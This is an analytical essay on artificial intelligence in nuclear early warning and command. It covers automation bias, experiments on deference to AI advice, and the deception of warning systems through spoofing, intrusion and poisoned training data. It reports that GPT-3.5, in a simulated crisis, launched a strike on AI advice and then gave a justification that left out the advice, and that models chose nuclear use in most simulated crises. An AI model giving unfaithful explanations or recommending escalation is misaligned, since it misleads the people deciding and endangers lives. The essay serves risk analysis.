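Automation bias is a fault in how a person uses a machine's output, as distinct from an error in the output itself. In September 1983 the Soviet warning system made an error, but Stanislav Petrov did not over-trust it. An officer who accepts a correct warning without looking at the evidence does show automation bias, but nobody notices because the warning was true.

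Automation bias also differs from delegation, in which a state lets a machine launch weapons without a human decision. A person with automation bias still decides and could reject the machine's recommendation. The principle of human control that Xi and Biden endorsed in 2024 rules out delegation, but a leader who approved a machine's recommendation within seconds would not clearly violate it.

Automation bias is hard to distinguish from justified reliance. A pilot flying through cloud should trust the instruments over her own sense of balance, because the instruments are more accurate. In a 2022 article on Russian military AI, which Su and Yuan excerpt, Wu Xiaoning and two co-authors apply similar reasoning to nuclear weapons. They write that if computers always processed data quickly and accurately, decision-makers should rely on AI to remove errors from their analysis, but that a large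 body of research shows AI cannot be fully trusted with the use of nuclear weapons.

How much to trust even a very accurate warning system depends on what it reports. The single-sensor system in the earlier worked example was safe to trust when it reported nothing, but only about 0.1 per cent of its alarms were real. After years of correct output, an officer could easily make the mistake of thinking that an alarm is almost certainly real because the system is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

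### Why a human decision may only confirm the machine's

The argument that people will defer to AI in nuclear warning has three premises: an officer or leader has only minutes to decide, cannot inspect how the model reached its conclusion, and would face severe consequences for doubting a warning that proved true. If all three hold, a person may have the formal power to decide but in practice only confirm the machine's assessment.

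Lack of time matters because checking the system's assessment takes longer than accepting it. Even an officer who distrusts the system may have no better option than to accept its assessment if calling a radar station would use up most of the time available.

The second premise is that an officer can't tell why a modern AI system reached its assessment. A neural network labels its input by multiplying and adding millions or billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a reason she could assess. She may see "ballistic missile, 97 per cent" but not whether the model responded to the heat of the plume or to a reflection that resembled it. Su and Yuan translate a Chinese passage, apparently from the 2021 article by Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing, which says that the warnings of intelligent systems are often hard to verify in the real world. The premise is weaker if the officer can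 still see each sensor's raw data. She doesn't need to know why a model reported a missile if she can see that the radar detected nothing.

Suppose an officer considers it 100 times worse to suppress a true warning than to pass on a false one. She should then pass on any warning that has more than about a 1 per cent chance of being true (1 ÷ 101). This rule is sensible if her superiors check the warning again. But if they assume that she has already checked it, a warning with a 2 per cent chance of being true could reach the top with everyone's apparent agreement.

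The leader faces different consequences, because nobody can undo a launch on a false alarm. If her surviving forces could retaliate after an attack, she should demand much stronger evidence than the officer did. The third premise applies fully only to leaders who believe they must launch early or lose most of their arsenal.

There are real cases from conventional air defence. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the operators had about a minute to decide. British investigators noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) present three case studies, covering Army and Navy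 air defence incidents, accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, and accidents involving Boeing and Airbus aircraft. They conclude that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

But people can also do harm by misreading a machine that is right. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The crew would have had less reason to fire if they had paid more attention to the computer.

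Petrov's 1983 decision shows that the three premises do not make deference inevitable. He had little time, could not see why the system had reported a launch, and faced terrible consequences if he was wrong. But he had his own idea of what a first strike would look like, and the warning did not match it. An officer who has learned what attacks look like mainly from the AI system would have less to check its warning against.

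### Chinese experts on relying too much on AI

The most detailed Chinese account of over-reliance on AI comes from Qi Haotian of Peking University, in the collection by 肖 and colleagues. Qi writes of "over-reliance" (过度依赖) and does not use a technical term for automation bias. He argues that, in a tense strategic contest, the risk of misjudgment would rise greatly if decision-makers depended too heavily on AI for information and advice. The danger he describes also requires a problem with the AI, such as biased or opaque algorithms, flawed training data, or inputs manipulated by an adversary. His argument therefore depends partly on the claims about unreliable AI in the previous section.

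Qi also warns against relying too much on institutions or individuals that use AI. A leader who has never seen an AI system's output may still act on it, because she trusts an adviser who trusts a staff officer who trusts the system. Such chains help explain Qi's concern about the "nesting" of AI. He writes that great powers have to manage a huge, complicated system, not just a few AI tools.

He sees a related danger at the theatre level, where AI may combine intelligence from several services and help commanders direct operations. He writes that a fast-moving battlefield could escape human commanders' control or "induce" (诱导) them to act, so that a chance incident quickly becomes a conflict that is hard to contain. Commanders would still give the orders, but the AI's account of events would have made one order seem obvious.

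Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, takes a similar view from the American side. A retired Air Force lieutenant general who led Project Maven, an early Pentagon AI programme, he warns that AI could give leaders "false confidence" in the information they use for nuclear decisions. As of September 2025, he had found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, but he considers its use in neighbouring systems, such as intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and information networks, all but certain. The boundary between the two is hard to draw, since the U.S. Air Force alone has more than 100 separate NC3 systems and many others feed into them.

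Shanahan adds that leaders may not know that AI has influenced their understanding of events. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarise reports of an adversary's military exercises. The summary goes into an intelligence assessment, and a week later that assessment makes a missile warning seem more plausible. The leader cannot correct for automation bias because she does not know that AI was involved. Shanahan expects that there may be no time to find out in a real crisis.

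An earlier article by Qi, published in 2025 in the Chinese *Journal of International Studies* (国际政治研究), suggests why governments may find this problem hard to detect. Qi distinguishes AI risks by how serious they are and how easy they are to identify. He writes that technical problems are usually easy to identify, while risks from complicated interactions and long-term, indirect effects are not. Automation bias seems to be in the second group. As long as the machine is right, an officer who checks its output will make the same decisions as one who does not. The difference can show only when the machine is wrong, which may be very rare in a warning system.

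Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng's CISS report, "Uncertainty", concerns the pressures that could lead governments to use AI they should not trust. In a passage translated by Su and Yuan, they write that AI can upset nuclear deterrence just by weakening a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate, even if that ability survives. Leaders would then have to decide very quickly and under greater pressure to strike first. States might also build more dangerous weapons to compensate, and the resulting arms race could force them to deploy unsafe AI. Chen and Zhu do not claim here that people trust machines too readily, so the passage supports the argument about automation bias only indirectly, by giving reasons to expect short deadlines and unreliable systems.

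Sources give different dates for this report. Su and Yuan give 2019, while the centre's English listing, CISS's *Uncertainties* (2020), gives 21 February 2020. Richter's article for the Jamestown Foundation cites a CISS text of 2 September 2019, which may be the same report. A CISS report cannot date from August 2018, as is sometimes stated, because Tsinghua did not found the centre until that November. Whichever later date is right, Chen and Zhu were writing before today's language models existed. The CISS listing describes the AI of the time as "weak AI", able to do only particular tasks.

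Other Chinese military writers worry more that commanders trust themselves too much. Wang Fengchun wrote in a Chinese ordnance journal in 2021 that intelligent command systems could help commanders break out of fixed patterns of thought based on limited experience. Wang was writing about military command in general, and the point is reasonable, because people also misjudge things when no computer is involved. But Petrov's belief that a first strike would not begin with five missiles was also a fixed idea, and a system built to overcome such ideas would have to distinguish the useful ones from the harmful ones.

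### The prediction that people will not believe an unexplained warning

In 2020, Wu Xiaolong, Shi Shaozhu and Xia Liangbin predicted nearly the opposite of what Qi did. In the extract translated by Su and Yuan, they argue that nuclear security depends on reliability and trust, so a system must be able to give explanations that make others trust it. If an AI system issues an instruction but cannot explain it, people are "unlikely to believe it". In the same article, they list the military's lack of trust among the main obstacles to building more autonomous nuclear launchers.

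If they are right, the opacity of AI protects against automation bias. Officers would check an unexplained warning or ignore it. That would limit the damage from a false alarm, but AI would also be little help in a real attack.

The prediction assumes that people need reasons before they believe something, but they often settle for a good record. Most drivers cannot explain how satellite navigation chooses a route, but they follow it because it has usually worked. Wu and his co-authors also describe a system that issues an instruction, which an officer would recognise as coming from a machine. An AI that removes clutter from a satellite feed or labels a radar track gives no instructions, and an officer may not think of its output as something to believe or disbelieve.

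### What the experiments found

Very few behavioural studies have examined automation bias in military settings, and there is no record of people responding to a real nuclear warning from modern AI. The closest evidence comes from survey experiments, in which people make decisions in imagined situations.

Studies of automation bias find that people are often overconfident in AI, while studies of "algorithm aversion" find that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise. These findings seem to conflict, and in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how knowledge of AI affects people's trust in it. In their experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task in an imagined security setting, with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described some of these advisers as highly competent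 and others as less so.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the description of the adviser's competence also affected how much people trusted the advice.

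On this evidence, neither Qi's account nor that of Wu's group fits everyone. People who have barely used AI may behave more as Wu's group predicts, while those who have taken a short course may be more likely to over-rely on it. The comparison with a human analyst is useful because people may defer to any expert, human or machine. But respondents identifying something in a survey face none of the consequences of reporting a nuclear attack.

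In May 2025, researchers ran a survey experiment of this kind with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared the results with those for 702 members of the public in nine countries. Michael Horowitz told the defence news site Defense One (2026) that the results suggested training could reduce automation bias among military personnel, but that the cadets' training was "probably not representative" of the American military at present. The comparison also can't show how much of any difference comes from training, because the academy selects its cadets and they differ from the public in age and education.

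An undergraduate thesis simulated conditions much closer to those in a nuclear warning centre, though it has not been peer reviewed and most of its participants had no relevant expertise. The 113 participants went through five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis they saw 25 warning indicators, such as a sudden silence in enemy communications, and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that the student had written but presented as the work of an AI model trained on military data.

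The first four crises served as practice, and participants learned after each one whether North Korea had launched. The AI's assessments were roughly right all four times for one group, while for another it made one glaring error, rating a low-risk situation as very dangerous. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a preemptive strike.

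| Group | Share that launched in the fifth crisis | Number of people that fits the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI right in all four practice crises | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI badly wrong in one practice crisis | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

People whose AI had always been right launched about three and a half times as often as people with no AI. Their own estimates of the danger also rose, even though the AI had used only the 25 indicators they could see. A single obvious failure during practice seemed to remove the effect.

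Because the groups were small, the gap of about 23 percentage points between the first two is imprecise, with a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 41 points. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the advice had some effect, but weak evidence about its size. The finding that one failure eliminated the bias is also uncertain, since a difference of ten points could easily go undetected in groups this small.

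It is also debatable how much of this was bias. A participant with less than two minutes to decide might reasonably trust an adviser that had been right four times out of four. The thesis had no group that received the same advice from a human expert, so it cannot separate automation bias from ordinary deference. People may be much more careful with real nuclear weapons than in a survey. But real officers would be under more stress, might have years of good experience with the system instead of four practice rounds, and would probably face far more data than they could read.

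The student also ran the experiment on two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from a consistently accurate AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are now several generations old, and later ones may behave differently, but the result is a reason for caution about using one model to check another's warning.

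In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 justified the decision by citing the warning data and did not mention the AI's advice. Since it had never launched on the same data alone, the data were probably not the real reason. Wu and his co-authors treat explanations as a way to make AI deserve trust, but a system can give a plausible explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. Such an explanation might lead officers to believe a false warning that they would have doubted without it.

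A study of language models from King's College London attracted much more attention in February 2026. According to a commentary in AI Frontiers, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated international crises. The study tested what models choose when they play decision-makers. A model that readily chose nuclear weapons would be a dangerous adviser if leaders deferred to it, but the study did not test whether they would. It also did not test whether a model could tell a missile from sunlight on a cloud. The commentary argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons has distracted researchers and policymakers from more realistic threats.

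### When people would trust too much and when too little

The predictions by Qi and by Wu's group can both be right, because they apply to different people at different times. Users will probably distrust a new system that they have recently seen fail, as the thesis suggests. After years without a visible error, the same users may stop checking it. Improvements in the technology could therefore increase automation bias. If a better filter cut false alarms from one a year to one every ten years, many officers would finish their service at the warning centre without ever seeing the system fail.

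How readily people question an AI's assessment also depends on their position in the warning chain. A president told that an AI has detected an attack has good reason to ask for proof, but an analyst seeing her thousandth correctly labelled satellite track that month has much less reason to question it. If the analyst relies on the label and the president relies on the analyst, the president's distrust of AI offers no protection. Qi describes this situation when he warns about relying on people who themselves rely on AI.

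The overall effect on risk depends on how many false alarms AI prevents and how readily people believe the ones that remain. The table is only an illustration, using the invented figures from the first section and the 3.5-fold increase from the thesis.

| Arrangement | False alarms reaching leaders per year | Chance that leaders believe one and launch | Chance of a mistaken launch over fifty years |
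|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1 | 1% | 5% |
| AI, same number of false alarms, more trust | 0.1 | 3.5% | 16% |
| AI, a tenth as many false alarms, more trust | 0.01 | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| AI, a tenth as many false alarms, much more trust | 0.01 | 25% | 12% |

In the third row, AI makes a mistaken launch less likely even though leaders have become more credulous, so automation bias alone does not show that AI would make nuclear warning more dangerous. If AI removes nine out of ten false alarms, the risk increases only if leaders become more than ten times as likely to believe the remaining ones. That is possible, because leaders who receive a false alarm every few months learn to expect them, while leaders who have never received one may assume that the first must be real. The remaining alarms would also tend to be the convincing ones, since the AI would have removed the obvious errors.

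Horowitz (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. The thesis suggests that this depends on the kind of experience, because the participants who trusted the AI too much had seen only its successes. But Horowitz thinks AI's effect on stability will depend most on second-strike capability. He thinks states will be less likely to use AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed if they are more confident that their forces can survive an attack. China's growing arsenal and mobile missiles should increase that confidence, but its new silos give it a reason to act on warnings quickly, which would leave its officers very little time to question the machine's assessment.

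## Spoofing, cyber intrusion and poisoned data

The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were accidents. An adversary trying to deceive a warning system can choose when to act, learn how officers check an alert and try to corrupt the evidence they rely on. Two sensors that would almost never give the same false reading by chance may do so if someone has tampered with both.

Chinese authors often warn about deception, but they tend to group very different kinds together. In a 2022 article that Su and Yuan excerpt, Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting warn that misjudgment could come from tampering with the data AI relies on, malicious interference with autonomous weapons, and political bots that spread false information. Another passage in the same collection, apparently by Chen, Ge and Song, moves directly from disguised missile launchers to "contaminated" training data. These problems need different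 remedies, since a stronger password, for example, doesn't help anyone detect a dummy missile.

### Five kinds of deception

| Kind of deception | What it corrupts | Likely result | Would a second, independent sensor expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive objects, such as decoys and disguised launchers | The scene the sensor observes | A missed attack if the object hides a weapon, a false alarm if it imitates one | Often, because it is hard to imitate both the heat and the radar echo of a missile |
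| Intrusion into a warning network | Data or software between the sensor and the officer | Either | Yes, if its data travels by a separate route |
| Inputs crafted to fool a classifier | The model's interpretation of what the sensor measured | Usually a missed attack | Usually, unless both sensors feed similar models |
| Poisoned training data | The model itself, long before a crisis | Either | Only if any model that interprets its data learned from a different source |
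| Faked messages or video of leaders | People's beliefs about the other side's intentions | Misjudgment, which can make a false alarm easier to believe | It can show that no missile is in flight, but not that nobody plans to launch one |

Deceptive objects are the oldest of these tricks. The sensor works correctly, but the object it detects is a dummy or a disguised weapon. Some long-range missiles release light decoys in space, where a balloon and a warhead follow the same path because there is no air to slow the balloon. Faking a whole launch is much harder, because the surest way to produce a convincing plume is to fire a large rocket. Deceptive objects are therefore mostly useful for hiding real weapons. Su and Yuan expect adversaries to conceal their mobile launchers or change the launchers' design to deceive intelligent surveillance systems. That would distort a country's picture of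 its enemy's forces before a war, but satellites could still detect the plume when a disguised launcher fired.

An intruder in a warning network can read, alter or block data on its way to the officer without touching the sensor. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu et al., 2021) uses the standard computer-security distinction between the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Copying data breaches its confidentiality. To create a false alarm, an intruder has to breach the data's integrity by inserting or changing a report. Cutting the link breaches availability and may be enough to hide an attack, although officers would at least know that something was wrong.

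Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network label it wrongly, even when a person sees nothing unusual. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. In a laboratory the attacker edits the image directly, but to fool a warning satellite the attacker would have to control the heat of a real missile in flight, which is far more difficult. The attacker would probably try to make a missile look harmless. An input that fools one model often fools others trained on similar data, so using near-identical models on two sensors would lose some of the benefit of having two.

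Data poisoning happens much earlier, when someone corrupts the examples from which a model learns so that it later misclassifies certain things. The model may pass every test because it fails only on inputs the attacker chose. One vulnerability in nuclear warning is that many models might learn from the same few sets of simulated attacks, though outsiders would struggle to reach simulations produced inside a military institute. Material from the open internet is much easier to corrupt. In the 2026 collection by 肖 and colleagues, Dong Ting (董汀) of CISS suggests that future influence campaigns may mainly target machines. Poor-quality content posted today could reappear years later as "authoritative background material" in an AI assistant's answers. Dong is writing about public opinion, but the point also applies to the intelligence analyst in Shanahan's warning, who uses a language model to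 summarise reports.

Faked messages and videos bypass the warning system. Dong notes that a convincing fake takes minutes to make but days or weeks to examine forensically, and that two governments that distrust each other may each assume within hours that the other ordered the fake.

A government planning a nuclear first strike wants its victim to miss the attack, so it has little reason to cause a false alarm that might prompt the victim to launch first. One exception would be triggering repeated false alarms so that officers learn to ignore them. Otherwise, a deliberate false alarm mainly serves a third party that wants two other countries to fight. The more likely danger between two rivals is that one misreads what the other is doing in its networks.

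### What the Chinese authors argue

In April 2025 Zhang Gaosheng (张高胜), of the China Institute of International Studies, published an article in The Paper, a Shanghai news site, on how AI in NC3 could increase the risk of nuclear escalation. According to Richter's English account for the Jamestown Foundation, Zhang identifies several mechanisms. Richter does not describe them individually, but writes that the dangers of miscalculation, system vulnerabilities and unintended escalation grow as AI spreads through nuclear infrastructure. This argument is too general to test easily. Extra software gives an intruder more places to attack, but how much this matters depends on where the software sits. A filter on a closed satellite link is much harder to reach than a program that processes news reports.

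Richter attributes the main argument of an October 2021 article in a Chinese information security journal to analysts at the National University of Defense Technology. They argue that AI-enabled cyberattacks could "paralyse" (瘫痪) nuclear weapons systems very quickly. The victim would have little time to detect the attack, issue a warning and identify the attacker, and so would feel more pressure to use its nuclear weapons in a crisis, especially if it planned to launch on warning.

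A government must know who attacked its networks before it can punish anyone, but it can detect incoming missiles without knowing this, as long as its radars still work. The victim would feel pressure to launch only if it expected to lose the ability to retaliate. That fear is reasonable if all orders pass through a few vulnerable links, but much less so if submarines and mobile missiles can receive orders by several routes. Launching nuclear weapons in response to a cyberattack would also break China's no-first-use pledge, even if the attack was real. The argument therefore works better as a warning about how nuclear states in general might behave than as a description of declared Chinese policy.

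AI could also help the defenders. Richter reports that Chinese authors expect it to search networks for weaknesses and detect long-running intrusions, and that some foresee a race in which each side keeps finding holes in the other's systems and closing its own. In a 2019 article that Su and Yuan excerpt, Luo Xi wrote that autonomous systems could help nuclear command withstand a cyberattack and recover from it, but could also search an opponent's systems for flaws and give the more advanced country a large advantage in the first round. Han Hongtao hoped for networks that repair themselves. None of these authors shows whether attackers or defenders would gain more, and the answer probably changes as the technology does.

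The same October 2021 article also describes the danger of deepfakes, which are fake video or audio made with AI. In Richter's account, someone could imitate a country's senior civilian or military leaders and leak the fake to another country's intelligence service, causing misperception and strategic misjudgment. A deepfake would do the most damage alongside another sign of danger. A recording of a general discussing a first strike proves little by itself, but an officer who has heard it may find the next ambiguous satellite alert easier to believe.

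The *PLA Daily* described a subtler method on 20 July 2021, apparently in the same article that argued against automated retaliation. An adversary who knows how an AI model weighs different kinds of information can lead it to a wrong conclusion by choosing what to reveal and what to hide. Richter calls this data poisoning, though that term usually means tampering with a model's training data, which this method need not do. The adversary need not fake anything either, so a second sensor would also report real events and would only confirm the misleading impression.

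A Soviet intelligence programme of the 1980s, known as RYAN, shows how this could work. The KGB told its officers abroad to watch for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in government buildings, and a computer model weighed many such indicators. Anyone who knew the indicators could have changed the model's result by leaving lights on or switching them off. Selective exposure of this kind threatens the assessment of an adversary's intentions much more than the detection of missiles, because a country can move its fuel trucks at night but can't stop a rocket engine from giving off heat.

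In her essay for the collection by 肖 and colleagues, Xiao Qian of CISS warns that governments may increasingly regard system failures as "hostile acts" (敌意行为), which she calls a seriously underestimated risk of the AI age. Such a misreading need not involve deception. She adds that where great powers already distrust one another, they could very easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

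Xiao's argument is strongest when the failing system is opaque. After the alarms of June 1980, engineers could trace the fault to a chip and replace it. If a neural network wrongly labels a harmless object as a warhead, there may be no broken part to find, and it is hard to prove that nobody tampered with the network. Suspecting an attack would also be partly rational. Xiao writes that AI is making sophisticated cyberattacks easier and the discovery of software flaws faster, and if attacks become more common, they will cause a larger share of unexplained failures. She gives no example of a government mistaking an AI failure for an attack, so her argument remains a forecast. But it depends on fewer conditions than the other arguments do, since an ordinary malfunction and a suspicious government would be enough to cause the mistake.

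Although Cai and Dai warned about altered data, they wrote in the same article that major powers' nuclear weapons would still survive a first strike in the foreseeable future and that AI would not change those countries' nuclear strategies. If they are right, a government whose warning system has been deceived can still wait without losing its ability to retaliate.

### An intrusion discovered during a crisis

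The study by Levite and colleagues gives the fullest account of how an intrusion could lead two governments towards nuclear war. The Carnegie Endowment in Washington and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies began it in 2017 and published it in English and Chinese. The Chinese experts they consulted included Cai Cuihong and researchers from the PLA's National Defense University and the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear warheads. The study relies on public sources, so it describes how governments might reason rather than what is in their networks.

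During a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese technicians might find an unfamiliar program on a server that passes radar data to a warning centre. At first, they might not know whether it was an intrusion, an undocumented update, or a fault that looked like an intrusion. Levite and colleagues point out that NC3 systems mix old and new components that engineers have patched and connected over many years, so even the few people with clearance to see everything may not fully understand them.

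Even if the technicians establish that a foreign intruder planted the program, they may not be able to tell from it whether the intruder meant to spy or to prepare an attack. An attacker has to explore a system from the inside first, just as a spy does. The study quotes an experienced cyber operator as saying "when you are in, you are in". Someone with enough access to copy radar data may later be able to use that access to alter or block it.

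This limits what any investigation can achieve. Suppose China's leaders believe that 1 in 20 such intrusions during a crisis is preparation for an attack. If spies and attackers leave the same traces, finding those traces gives the leaders no reason to change their estimate. A more suspicious government that began at 1 in 2 will also keep its estimate, and each will believe the evidence supports its original view.

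If China detected a cyber intrusion, its leaders would probably suspect the United States. Levite and colleagues write that if China believes Washington is seeking "left of launch" capabilities, meaning ways to disable missiles before they take off, it could treat any intrusion as a deliberate American attack on its nuclear deterrent, even while the source was uncertain. According to Richter, Chinese analysts cite the Bush and Obama administrations' efforts to sabotage North Korea's nuclear programme by cyberattack as a sign of what China could face.

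Even an American intruder might not have been looking for anything nuclear. According to the study, some Chinese warning equipment, including over-the-horizon radars, may serve both nuclear and conventional operations, and China may use one command system for both kinds of missile. An American team seeking information on air defences around Taiwan could have entered a nuclear warning network without realising it. Secrecy makes this more likely, because cyber operators seldom know much about nuclear command, and the people who run nuclear forces seldom know what the cyber operators are doing.

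China's leaders now have to act, and each option has a drawback. If they disconnect the server, they may lose radar data in the middle of a crisis. If they leave it connected, they may have to rely on data that somebody else can change. They could also disperse their mobile missiles or raise the alert level, which would protect their forces but be visible from space.

Washington sees the missiles leave their bases at about the time it loses access to the network. Levite and colleagues explain that one reason to spy on an adversary's nuclear command is to make sure it is not preparing to attack. By removing the intruder, China takes away that reassurance just as its forces start to look more threatening. Both governments now have more reason for fear, although each took a defensive step.

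If a missile alarm then sounds in China, how the leaders interpret it could depend on their view of the intruder, even if the alarm and the program are the same. In the crisis week of the earlier worked example, an alarm from a single sensor had about a 34 per cent chance of being real. That chance is unchanged if the leaders think the intruder is only spying. It falls to about 13 per cent if they think there is a 5 per cent chance that the intruder will plant a false alarm that week. It rises to about 72 per cent if they see the intrusion as a sign of a coming attack and raise their estimate of the probability of an attack that week from 1 to 5 per cent.

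Chinese cyber espionage could also alarm the United States. Levite and colleagues report that Chinese experts see their country as the weaker cyber power and assume Washington knows that China's arsenal is too small to disarm the United States. China may therefore underestimate how threatening its espionage looks to Americans, who do not necessarily share either assumption. American experts also worry that China's senior leaders do not closely supervise the country's cyber operators.

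Several things could stop this sequence short of war. An intrusion or suspicious program, unlike an incoming warhead, does not by itself require a response within minutes. No publicly known case has gone past the early stages. The study lists nuclear conflict as one of four serious consequences, alongside accidental nuclear use, crisis escalation and long-term instability such as arms racing. It describes inadvertent effects as the most important category the two countries could address in the near term.

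Fear of intrusion can increase the danger even if nobody finds an intrusion. Levite and colleagues warn that a state that doubts its own NC3 may adopt launch on warning or give local commanders advance authority to launch. It may also bring AI into its analysis and decision-making to make up for the lost confidence. But they expect AI in NC3 to make overreaction more likely, because governments may blame a malfunction on a cyberattack or receive a false missile warning.

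### Whether a third party could provoke two nuclear powers

Some Chinese writers fear that the deception could come from a third party. Richter reports a concern that the spread of AI and cyber capabilities could let third parties and terrorists sow discord between nuclear states through "smart intrusions" (智能入侵), and Su and Yuan warn that "opponents or third parties" might contaminate training data. A CISS collection by 肖 and colleagues, published in March 2026, covers the wider subject of AI misuse by non-state actors. Its opening essay is by Lu Chuanying, one of the Chinese co-authors of the joint study with Carnegie.

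The idea predates AI. Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war between two powers that a third had started. James Johnson revived the term in a 2021 article on AI and autonomy, which Su and Yuan list among the representative Western works on the subject. He has also described a scheme in which hackers plant fake footage in one state's intelligence systems that shows another state's commanders plotting a first strike. The deepfake scenario in the Chinese article of October 2021 is so similar that it may derive from his work. Two PLA analysts had already derived their 2020 list of nuclear uses for AI from Johnson's work.

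An earlier Western report, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (RAND Corporation, 2018), put more emphasis on attacks against the AI itself. In it, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn warned that an adversary might subvert an AI system that a nuclear power relied on. This is a danger even if the system only gives advice. Johnson treats AI as both a weapon and a target, since it can also produce the fakes and help with the intrusion. The Chinese texts from 2021 contain both ideas. *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* (Johnson and Krabill, 2020) acknowledged that the subject had "more questions than answers", and most of these scenarios are still untested.

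An outsider would find it very difficult to cause a convincing false alarm. States generally keep their warning networks separate from the internet. The outsider would have to get into the network, insert a plausible attack, and make the satellite and radar data agree on its timing and direction. The deception would also have to hold up when the radar stations were telephoned, and leaders would have to believe that the attack made political sense. In 1979, exercise data that looked realistic still failed the check against the sensors.

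Isolating a network from the internet does not fully protect it. Levite and colleagues say Chinese scholars often cite the Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant that had no internet connection. The Defense Science Board, a US advisory panel, warned in 2013 that most US nuclear systems had not been fully assessed for resilience against the most capable cyber attackers. Nuclear command also depends on power supplies and shared communications that may be less secure. But Stuxnet is widely thought to have been built by the United States and Israel, which had great resources and years to prepare. It shows that a capable state might get into an isolated network, not that a terrorist group could, and it involved nothing as complicated as deceiving two kinds of sensor at once.

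A third party could provoke a crisis more easily than it could fake a missile attack, by breaking into one country's less protected military networks and leaving evidence that pointed to the other. Levite and colleagues describe two deceptions of this kind, both reportedly by Russian hackers. One group took over Iranian hackers' tools and used them against organisations in at least 35 countries, so some victims may at first have blamed Iran. Another planted signs of North Korean authorship in malware used against the 2018 Winter Olympics. Investigators eventually traced both operations to Russia, which suggests that false flags often fail in the end, but a government in a crisis may have to decide how to respond before investigators can identify the attacker.

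The closest real case was a hoax phone call that involved no AI or hacking. In November 2008, two days after terrorists began their attack on Mumbai, a caller pretending to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, reached Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. According to the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, Pakistan put its air force on high alert for about a day. American officials contacted Mukherjee, who denied making the call, and the alarm subsided.

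The hoax supports part of the Chinese concern. One person with a telephone brought two nuclear powers closer to war, and AI has since made it much easier to imitate a minister's voice. But Pakistan's sensors showed no attack, and there was time to call Mukherjee. A fake call like this would be far more dangerous just before an accidental missile alarm, when leaders might have only minutes to find out whether either was true.

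## Compressed decision time

Many Chinese authors fear that AI will further shorten the time leaders have to check a warning of incoming missiles. During the Mumbai crisis of 2008, American officials had time to ask Pranab Mukherjee whether he had really threatened Pakistan, but a leader who hears that missiles are on the way might have no time for such a call. Other Chinese authors want AI because it speeds up decisions. Su and Yuan list shorter decision times among both the benefits and the risks of military AI, since forces could react sooner but leaders could miscalculate.

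"Compressed decision time" covers three things. Faster processing shortens the time a warning system needs to turn sensor data into an assessment. Faster weapons and operations shorten the time before an attack does its damage. And leaders who fear losing their nuclear forces may hurry even when no missile is in flight. Only faster processing concerns the warning system, and it can give leaders more time to decide, because they receive the assessment earlier and the missile takes just as long to arrive.

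### A time budget for a missile warning

A ballistic missile's flight time depends mainly on the distance it travels. The times below are calculated for the path that needs the least energy, ignoring air resistance and the details of the engine burn.

| Distance | Comparable to | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 km | Missile fields in the northern United States to Beijing | About 31 minutes |
| 4,000 km | Guam to Beijing | About 18 minutes |
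| 2,000 km | Tokyo to Beijing | About 12 minutes |

A submarine can therefore threaten a capital with much less notice than a missile silo on another continent, and firing on a lower path can shorten the notice a little more. Hypersonic glide vehicles shorten warning by flying low enough to stay below a ground radar's horizon for longer, though infrared satellites can still detect the rocket that launches them. Glide vehicles are generally no faster than ballistic missiles over the same distance, because the air slows them down.

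Now suppose a state wants to launch its own missiles before the attack lands. The figures for each step are illustrative.

| Step | 30-minute flight | 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the warning | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Leaders confer | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Sending the order and launching | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Time left to decide | 14 minutes | None (4 minutes short) |
| Time left if AI cuts assessment to 1 minute | 18 minutes | 0 minutes |

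For the 30-minute flight, AI adds four minutes to the 14 that leaders already had. That is a real gain.

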